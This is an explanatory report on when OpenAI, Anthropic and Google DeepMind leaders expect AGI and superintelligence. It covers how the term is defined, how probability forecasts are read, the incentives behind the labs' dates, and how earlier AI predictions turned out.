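# AI Companies' Timelines to AGI and Superintelligence, and What They Imply for Profit, Speed and Survival

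## What a timeline is and who decides by it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do, or superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human experts. Academics and amateurs have made such forecasts for decades. The heads of the companies building the most capable systems now make them too, and most expect AGI within a few years. They also decide how much their companies spend, how fast they develop AI and how much danger they accept.

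Those companies are called frontier labs. The three that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and whose chief executive is Sam Altman; Anthropic, which makes Claude and whose chief executive is Dario Amodei; and Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company. Others, such as Elon Musk's xAI, work at or near the same level. The race is close. A study for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), counted four labs that released major new models within 25 days in late 2025, each briefly taking the lead on benchmarks.

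### What the forecasts are about

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and, independently, to Shane Legg, who suggested it as a book title in 2001 and later co-founded DeepMind. The term has never had one agreed meaning. The best-known definition is from OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

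"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that a person has to steer. "Outperform" means that matching humans is not enough. "Most" could mean 51% of paid work or 95%, and if paid work includes nursing and plumbing, AGI requires good robots. OpenAI has also defined AGI more vaguely, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as systems "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a lower bar, using AGI to mean a system about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Burnell and colleagues, at the same lab, propose measuring progress on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, against a sample of adults with at least a secondary education. People might use AGI for a system that beats the median adult on all ten or for one that reaches the 99th percentile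 on all ten, though the two systems would be very different.

Amodei avoids the term and writes instead of "powerful AI", which his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes as a model "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", able to work alone on a task for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". AI systems meet the parts of such a definition at different times. One of his examples of such intelligence is proving unsolved mathematical theorems, which AI systems already do. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers.

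Superintelligence also has several definitions. The Decoder reported that in April 2026 OpenAI defined it as AI that outperforms the smartest people even when those people have AI to help them. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence reliably beats groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and takes a tenth of the time or less. These hypothetical experts have only the technology of 2010, so they can't win by building a superintelligence first.

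The automated AI researcher is a narrower target than AGI in the charter's sense and may arrive first, since it needs to be good at only one kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had reached an earlier stage, the "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The full researcher, which OpenAI is aiming for by March 2028, would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). The gap is still considerable, as over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. The milestone matters because AI that does AI research could produce better AI, which would then do the research faster. This loop, called recursive self-improvement,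 is the main reason to think superintelligence might follow AGI quickly.

Changing the definition of AGI can move a forecast by years, even if the forecaster's beliefs about the technology stay the same. In a December 2025 interview, Legg gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He meant an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected "full AGI", which would also cover feats such as devising new scientific theories, three to six years later. So it is fair to report that he expects AGI around 2028, or between 2031 and 2034, depending on the definition.

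The effect is much larger in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss. The median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They attribute the 69-year gap partly to the time firms take to adopt what machines can do, and partly to the wording of the question. The wording probably explains much of the gap, because a job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine that is better and cheaper at every task should be nearly able to do every job.

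Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside a lab), when it spreads into ordinary products, and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, though, since people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still forecast very different dates.

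### Most likely year, median and tail

Even with the definition settled, a timeline is not a year. It is a spread of probability over many years, and a single date is a summary of it. Summaries can differ a good deal. Here is an invented forecaster's view of when AGI, on some fixed definition, will arrive:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
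| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 12% | 40% |
| 2030 | 8% | 48% |
| 2031 | 7% | 55% |
| 2032–2035 | 15% | 70% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 85% |
| After 2050, or never | 15% | – |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2028, with an 18% chance. Yet the forecaster thinks there is a 72% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year. The median, the point at which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, falls in 2031. The mean is later still because the distribution has a long tail. If the last 15% of the probability falls in 2075 on average, the mean date is about 2038. If some of that 15% stands for "never", there is no mean date.

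Real forecasts have this lopsided shape. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) cites the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting AGI early. He was then forecasting AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval (which excludes the earliest and latest 10% of his probability) ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord, a philosopher who works on risks to humanity's future, thinks a policymaker who understood all this would conclude that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". Ord admits that this undersells the forecast, but he considers it a better summary than "four years".

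Confusing the two statistics has misled newspaper readers. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives around the year its authors considered most likely. When the group released a new model months later, several newspapers compared that year with the new model's median-style output and reported a delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected to the comparison. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but some of the reported delay came only from comparing a mode with a median.

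For planning, the whole spread of a forecast matters more than any single point on it. Ord splits Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, with 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would be preparing for a case that Kokotajlo thought would probably not happen. Genewein and colleagues argue that when growth feeds on itself, small differences in assumed growth rates widen so quickly that the mean or median forecast may be of little use to decision-makers.

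Forecasts can also depend on a condition that people omit when quoting them. Since a later update in 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Such a date cannot show that a slowdown is impossible, because the forecasters assumed there would not be one.

### Putting two dates together

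Statements about superintelligence often come in two parts: a date for AGI, and a guess at the length of the gap that follows, which people in the field call takeoff. Suppose a more confident forecaster than the one in the table gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2028. Suppose she also thinks that, if AGI does come by then, superintelligence has a 70% chance of following within two years. Then the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 is at least

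0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, or 35%.

The figure is "at least" 35% because the multiplication covers only one way of reaching superintelligence by the end of 2030. It leaves out cases where AGI comes in 2027 and superintelligence three years later, or where AGI comes in 2029 and superintelligence within months. If she gave AGI a further 10% chance of arriving during 2029, and superintelligence a 50% chance of then following by the end of 2030, the minimum would rise by 5 points to 40%.

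The 70% has to apply to the cases in which AGI comes early. If AGI came by 2028 only because the labs had made one enormous investment they couldn't repeat, the next step might be slower than usual. Adding medians can also overstate the odds. Even odds of AGI by the end of 2028, and even odds that takeoff then lasts two years or less, guarantee only a 25% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030, not 50%.

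### What a date is worth, and to whom

Turning a date into a decision takes three more quantities. The figures here are for illustration only.

A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A person with a 1% yearly chance of dying has a just under 10% chance of dying within ten years. A discount rate is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. At 3% a year, $100 due in ten years counts as about $74 today. Catastrophe risk is the chance that building AGI or superintelligence kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Unlike a hazard rate, it applies to the act of building rather than to each year that passes, so waiting does not in itself increase it, and may reduce it if people use the time well.

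Sarma and colleagues observe that two people who accept the same forecast may reach different conclusions, because they want different things and can bear different risks. Four kinds of decision-maker matter most for the labs' timelines.

A company wants revenue and a lead over its rivals. An early date for AGI makes every month of delay look risky, since a competitor may get there first. OpenAI's charter sets a different standard on paper. It says the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. The typical trigger for this commitment is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

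That clause depends on a median, and a wide forecast may never trigger it. The forecaster in the table gives AGI a 28% chance of arriving in the two years from the start of 2027. If 2027 passes without it, the chance for the next two years is 33% (30 of the remaining 90 points). If 2028 passes too, the chance falls back to 28%. Without new evidence to narrow the forecast, AGI could arrive before the chance reached 50%, and any single rival's chance would be lower still.

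The company's investors want a return. They can lose no more than they put in, and they can own shares in several labs at once, so which lab wins matters less to them than it does to the lab. They also discount later returns, so a payoff in 2045 has to be much larger than one in 2030 to be worth as much to them today.

For a person who wants to live, the main quantities are the hazard rate and the catastrophe risk. Someone old or ill may not survive a long delay, and may gain a great deal from early superintelligence if it brings better medicine, though Genewein and colleagues caution that even a superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing. Someone young and healthy can wait longer for the catastrophe risk to fall.

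A society may also count people who are not yet born. How much they count depends mostly on the discount rate. At 3% a year, a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth of its size, so a rate that suits an investor gives later generations almost no weight. A society that counts them in full has much more to lose from a permanent catastrophe than from a few years' delay. The head of a frontier lab usually belongs to all four groups, as an executive, a shareholder, a mortal and a citizen, and a forecast of 2028 gives that person reasons both to hurry and to wait.

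## What the labs have said about when AGI will arrive

By the autumn of 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all giving dates for AGI before 2030, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it had already arrived. In January they had been much further apart. They are not all waiting for the same thing, though. The main dated claims are these:

| Speaker | When he spoke | What he expected | When he expected it | Confidence he stated |
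|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Early 2025 | AI as intelligent as Nobel laureates in many fields, able to do any remote work | In two, three or "maybe four" years | 70–80% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal) | "We may totally fail" |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | December 2025 | "Minimal AGI" | By 2028 | 50% |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | A system with all human cognitive capabilities | By the end of the decade | 50% |
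| Amodei | January 2026 | AI at Nobel level in many fields | Not "that far off" 2026 or 2027 | None |
| Amodei | Mid-2026 | Powerful AI | In a year or two, if scaling laws hold | "Likely" |
| Altman | August 2026 | An internal system that OpenAI would call AGI | By the end of 2026 | None |
| Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | AGI, as he understands it | Already here | Personal belief |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognition | In two to three years | None |

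Only three of the nine claims include a percentage, and all three date from January 2026 or earlier. A date without a percentage is hard to use because readers can't tell whether it is the speaker's most likely year or median year.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has changed its predicted dates less than its descriptions of what will arrive. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He also suggested that AGI might come during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a TIME article. By August he was saying that the term itself was not useful, as Goldman (2025) noted in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. In September he gave the German newspaper Die Welt a looser forecast, saying he would be "very surprised" if 2030 came without "extraordinarily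 capable models" that do things people cannot, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. AI systems that prove theorems no mathematician had proved arguably meet that description already.

OpenAI announced its roadmap in a livestream on 28 October 2025. It wanted an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman wrote in a recap on X that "we may totally fail at this goal" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). During the livestream, one presenter said of the dates, "We may be completely wrong about them," according to a viewer's published notes, *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*.

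OpenAI's March 2028 target is for an automated researcher, though people often read it as a date for AGI. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* has "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028" in its headline, but the same article reports that Altman declined to give a date when asked "When will AGI happen?" He replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that AGI would be a process lasting a number of years. He preferred to aim for the automated researcher and "define what that means".

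OpenAI's definition has since shifted. In June 2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working alongside its own staff. In September OpenAI reported "strong progress" towards the automated researcher by the original date, and described a system that would work under human supervision. The June wording is easy to meet. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was already running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Hours are a poor measure of research, and high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Still, in March 2028 OpenAI could truthfully report success under the June wording and failure under the October one.

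Altman gave the boldest date in August 2026, when he told TIME that he expected an internal system OpenAI would call AGI by the end of the year (Heath, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*, 2026). Outsiders would find this hard to check, because an internal system may stay out of public view for months and OpenAI decides what it would call AGI. Within days, Altman was describing AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence' with Astra model release*.

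Brockman went further, though in softer language. In spring 2026, he said AGI was "70-80% there" by his personal definition (*OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*, The Next Web, 2026). On 3 September, at the briefing for OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios, 2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a more hedged version from the same day, "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." Brockman once expected AGI to arrive in a single big moment, but now thinks it has come in bits and pieces.

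In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and proposed testing for it by asking whether a system behaves as one would expect of "a real AI", something that can learn from its user and adapt. It is hard to imagine a result that would clearly pass or fail this test.

The public evidence for the claim was mostly benchmark scores. Forlini reported that on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, Astra scored 99.9% with an enhanced set of supporting tools and 66% with the standard set, compared with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous best model. But Walsh, one of the experts in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, pointed out that the benchmark covers only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems, and doubted that a single test for AGI could ever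 exist. Johnson, another of the experts, did not think Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by.

OpenAI's charter does define AGI, but its requirement of high autonomy is harder for Astra to meet, because people often had to step in when OpenAI's agents took on longer research tasks. Those tasks date from before Astra's launch, so it may need less help, but it would have to need much less to count as highly autonomous.

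Declaring AGI also used to have financial consequences for OpenAI. Its 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit, according to the technology site Tech Trenches. Until the companies amended their deal in April 2026, reaching AGI would have given OpenAI a way to stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, so announcing it could have started a dispute over a great deal of money. By September, Brockman could welcome the AGI era without affecting the contract, which may be part of why he did.

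Altman has meanwhile begun to talk about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that people can no longer understand or control it. In July 2026 he said that it had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In a podcast released on 6 December, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders' *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026). He gave no date and said he could not make a confident prediction about 2029. He uses the term too inconsistently for anyone to forecast the event, since he placed it in the past in July and in the future in December.

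### Anthropic

Amodei's date has changed the least of the three, though it was always less exact than the usual quotations suggest. In early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he expected models as intelligent as Nobel laureates across many fields in "another two years, three years, maybe four years". He expected them to do anything a person can do on a computer, including tasks that take months. He put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent and added that the technology might also stop where it was.

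That range runs from 2027 to 2029. Other versions from the same year were earlier. Anthropic's written forecast was for late 2026 or early 2027. At Davos in January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, said Amodei had predicted in Paris that such a model would arrive by "26, 27", and asked whether he stood by that. He answered, "I don't think that's going to turn out to be that far off." According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said he could easily see the process taking a few years, but that it was "very hard for me to see how it could take longer than that". If he had to guess, he said, it would go faster than people imagine.

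People tend to drop hedges like these when they repeat a forecast. On the same panel, Amodei guessed that "we might be" six to twelve months from the point where AI does "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work from end to end. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Amodei told a Davos audience AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year.

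Amodei gave his most recent estimate in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from mid-2026, where he wrote that powerful AI is likely if AI's scaling laws "continue for only a year or two longer". That points to 2027 or 2028. This is about a year later than the company's "late 2026 or early 2027", but no later than the two to four years he gave the Council, and the end of the range is slightly earlier.

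### Google DeepMind

Hassabis has moved much more than Amodei. At Davos in January 2026 he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline" as the year before, which Minton Beddoes summarized as a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade. He meant "all" strictly. In a separate talk that week, Kahn reported, he included the "highest levels of human creativity" and said today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI. Kahn also reported that he put AGI five to ten years away, which is 2031 to 2036. The two January estimates do not quite agree, because a 50% chance by the end of 2030 puts about half of the probability before that range begins.

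By October, Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years. "It's soon," he told the Wall Street Journal. "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, takes this to mean roughly 2028 or 2029. She notes that earlier in 2026 the Journal reported his estimate as three to five years, while other outlets cite longer ranges from the winter, so the exact path is in dispute. Nobody disputes that his timeline has shortened. Kahn's report gave his range as five to ten years, and within nine months the earliest date in that range had moved up by more than two years and the latest by more than six.

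He does not seem to have reached that forecast by weakening his definition of AGI. In October he still defined it as the full range of human cognition, and he has proposed a demanding check, the Einstein test. Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Almost no human could pass this test, which is far harder to meet than the median-person standard that his colleagues Genewein and co-authors use for AGI.

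The test is clearer than most definitions of AGI, but it would be awkward to run. Labs now train on far more text than people had written by 1911, so a failure might only mean that the system had too little to read. If it succeeded, people might suspect that some later physics had slipped into the training data. The starting year also matters. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, so the system would start with several of the theory's best ideas and have to finish it.

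Hassabis may now be the most optimistic senior figure at his lab, after accounting for different definitions of AGI. In December 2025, Legg gave even odds for "minimal AGI" in 2028, but he put "full AGI", which is closer to what Hassabis means, in the early 2030s. Legg may also have changed his view since then.

### The reasons they give

Amodei argues mainly from a trend. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2019 and 2020, he and others then at OpenAI noticed that fairly simple AI systems get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks when developers use more computing power and data. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws. His group first measured them on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that they would hold for models costing billions. He says people then raised many objections, but the models improved anyway. In the 2026 essay he cites over a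 decade of evidence, and notes that within four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

The trend has two sources, and he put numbers on both in 2025. Better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of intelligence about fourfold a year. Companies were also raising what they spent on training about tenfold a year. A lab that does both gets

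4 × 10 = 40

times as much effective training each year. The larger of those factors cannot last. A training run that costs $1 billion today and grows tenfold a year costs $1 trillion in three years' time, which no company can pay. At that point, and probably well before it, progress has to rely on better algorithms and much slower growth in spending. So the argument is at its strongest for dates within the next few years. If scaling has not produced powerful AI by about 2029, the trend that made 2027 look likely will probably have slowed, and the wait could be long. This fits the shape of Amodei's own forecast, in which the alternative to success within four years is a decade of laughter.

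The argument also has a gap that more data on the trend cannot fill. The best-known scaling laws describe how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as training grows, but they do not identify the point on that curve at which a model becomes a Nobel-level biologist. Amodei estimates that point himself, drawing on considerable experience, by judging how far recent models have come and how far they have left to go.

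The other main basis for these forecasts is recursive self-improvement. At Davos, Amodei said he expected it to be the key driver of progress, and reported that some of his engineers no longer write code and only edit what the model writes. He also said that AI cannot easily speed up some parts of the loop, such as chip manufacturing and model training. Altman and Pachocki likewise expect AI's own research to determine the pace of progress "within the next few years".

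OpenAI has published the most data on this. At the start of 2026 its typical researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August the typical researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher reached a record that month. These figures show that AI is doing a large amount of work in AI research, but not how much faster the research is going. OpenAI points out that its computing power grew over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments anyway, and that the tasks agents do worst will take up a growing share of people's time. If a fifth of a project still has to run at human speed, the project can go at most five times faster, however fast AI does the rest. Brockman's figure of 80% of OpenAI's code has the same limitation, since The Next Web cautions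 that researchers still dispute how much AI coding tools raise productivity.

The leaders' remaining reason for their forecasts is evidence that outsiders have not seen. "Take our word for it," Altman told Axios (2026) the day before Astra's launch, promising "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". He expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing". At a customer demonstration that TIME attended, 16 AI agents worked together on a research-level mathematics problem.

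Lab leaders do have private knowledge of this kind, but it covers only the near future. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022 and went on sale the following March. A head start of about half a year is a good reason to take Altman seriously about the end of 2026. It is a much weaker reason to trust what the leaders say about 2028, because nobody has trained the models of 2028 and the leaders are extrapolating like everyone else.

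### What Hassabis thinks is missing

In January Hassabis accepted much of what Amodei had said about coding but disagreed about how far it would carry over to other fields. He argued that code and mathematics are easier to automate, partly because the answers can be verified. A computer can run a program or check a proof, so a lab can set a model millions of problems and reward it automatically for the right answers. In much of natural science, somebody has to make the compound or run the experiment to check an answer, and that takes time.

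Hassabis also thought that systems lacked some abilities altogether, and guessed that AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs. Kahn lists learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Hassabis ranked the ability to come up with the right question or theory above these, and considered it "much much harder" than solving a problem that someone else had posed. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and others like it do not answer this objection, because people had already supplied the conjectures. A model that "invents new things", as Altman hopes Astra will, would address it if inventing includes choosing its own questions.

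Brockman disagrees with Hassabis about memory. Today's models do not keep learning once their training ends, but an agent can get round this by writing notes to itself and reading them later. Brockman thinks this approach has gone "unreasonably far", and that it matters little whether a memory is stored in notes or in the model's internal settings, so long as the system adapts to what its user needs. He may be right about office work, where a new employee with thorough notes can be very useful within a week. He seems less likely to be right about the kind of learning Hassabis has in mind, in which a scientist spends years on a subject and comes to see it differently, because notes can record a conclusion without passing on the skill that produced it. If Brockman is right, labs already have one of the missing ingredients; otherwise somebody still has to invent it, and the timing of an invention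 is harder to predict than the course of a trend. Hassabis shortened his own forecast anyway, and the October reports do not explain which of the gaps he thinks have closed.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, argued at Davos the same week that large language models, which power ChatGPT and Claude, will never reach humanlike intelligence because they cannot predict the physical consequences of actions. "Language is easy," he said, citing the absence of household robots as evidence. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found a company that builds the alternative, so he has as much to gain from his forecast as the others have from theirs. Brockman disagrees with him. He said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models can go is over, and that "it is going to go to AGI".

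### Forecasts, goals and publicity

Amodei, Hassabis and Legg have forecast what they believe will happen, whereas OpenAI's March 2028 date is a goal. Companies set some goals that they expect to meet and others to make people work harder, and OpenAI has never put a probability on meeting this one. The goal is good evidence of what the company is building, but weak evidence of when it will finish. Altman's date of the end of 2026 is something between a forecast and a goal, because he was predicting what a company he runs would do.

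Many of these remarks also came when money was at stake. OpenAI presented its roadmap on the day it finished converting into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). When Altman spoke to TIME, OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing by 2027, and Anthropic was expected to list sooner. In a video from just after his company SpaceX listed in June 2026, Elon Musk said that AI and robots would produce so many goods that money would stop being relevant "at some point in the future".

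An early date helps a company that needs investors, so it is reasonable to suspect that the labs' dates lean early. A forecast's closeness to a funding round is weak evidence of this, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been raising money more or less continuously, and almost anything their leaders say will fall close to a round or a listing. Leaders can also have policy reasons to give an early date. Amodei published his "year or two" alongside a proposal for compulsory testing of the most powerful models, and a near date strengthens the case for quick legislation.

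Google's parent company owns and funds Hassabis's lab, so he has less need than Altman or Amodei to impress outside investors. For most of the period he gave later dates than they did, as one would expect if fundraising led them to give earlier ones. In 2026 his date moved most of the way to theirs, with no new need for money to explain the change. This suggests that the labs' research results are driving at least part of the optimism. His shift is not quite independent confirmation, though, because the three men follow the same research, compete for the same staff and hear one another's forecasts at the same events.

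## How earlier predictions turned out

Most of the labs' dates for AGI are still years away, so nobody can check them yet. But the people who gave those dates also made shorter-term predictions about code, agents and research, and the dates for several of those have arrived. Forecasters with no commercial stake in AI have a track record too. How accurate each group appears depends a good deal on the scoring method.

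### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. He was partly checking his own prediction. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for the labs' hype.

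He concluded that he and nearly everyone else had been too cautious. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were almost the only people who were too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

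Many of his numbers come from an expert forecasting panel that he joined in August 2025:

| Measure | Whose forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon (80%) | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
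| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming. An AI system's time horizon, which the evaluation group METR measures, is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so the typical forecast was even less accurate than his.

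Todd attributes some of his misses to assuming that scores rise by the same amount each year. A score that doubles every year goes from 2% to 4%, then to 8%, 16% and 32%, so most of the visible progress comes late. Someone who saw the rise from 2% to 4% and expected the same gain again would forecast 6% instead of 8%. Todd also could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and he often forecast something halfway between the new trend and the old one, but the new trend continued.

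An analysis published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters also underestimated AI progress on benchmarks in an earlier tournament, where they were competing for money.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. Respondents guessed too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs (they expected 88%, and the result was 81%). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions, and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate, although not all of the questions concerned AI.

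Forecasters greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and programming, but their predictions about the economy were about right. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### Right direction, wrong date

Lab leaders do much worse under a stricter rule that counts only whether a prediction came true by its deadline. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) uses this rule to grade 11 well-known predictions. It had settled five by early September, and only one was correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had bet that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer, was wrong when he claimed in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. The number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The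 other three misses came from the heads of AI companies: Amodei on code, Musk on AI smarter than any human, and Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025.

Amodei's missed prediction shows how much a forecast's result depends on the way it is scored. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but by September it was not. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* cites a later assessment that put large companies' public estimates of AI's share at around 25–30%. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), from an anonymous website, says the prediction "quietly became 'at Anthropic'" after the deadline passed.

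At the leading labs, though, Amodei was not far off. By spring 2026, Brockman put AI's share of OpenAI's code at 80%. That was a little over a year after Amodei's prediction, about twice the longest time he had given and within the three times that Todd's rule allows. Amodei was therefore wrong by date but roughly right by lag if "code" means code at the leading labs, and probably wrong by both measures if it means everybody's code. Scoring by lag is more lenient partly because the scorer can choose the more favorable reading.

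Musk's prediction is harder to defend. In March 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which was 21 months away. Todd's rule allows three times that long, so the prediction can't be counted as failed until the middle of 2029. Scoring by lag works for predictions of a few months, but it gives longer ones so much extra time that the verdict comes too late to be useful. The prediction is also vague about which abilities count as "smarter". AI systems have proved theorems that no human could, while OpenAI's agents still needed a person's help with many tasks that would take a researcher an afternoon.

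By contrast, OpenAI built its research intern on time, by its own measurements. In October 2025 Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had one. Adding this to the Ledger's list would bring the score to two out of six.

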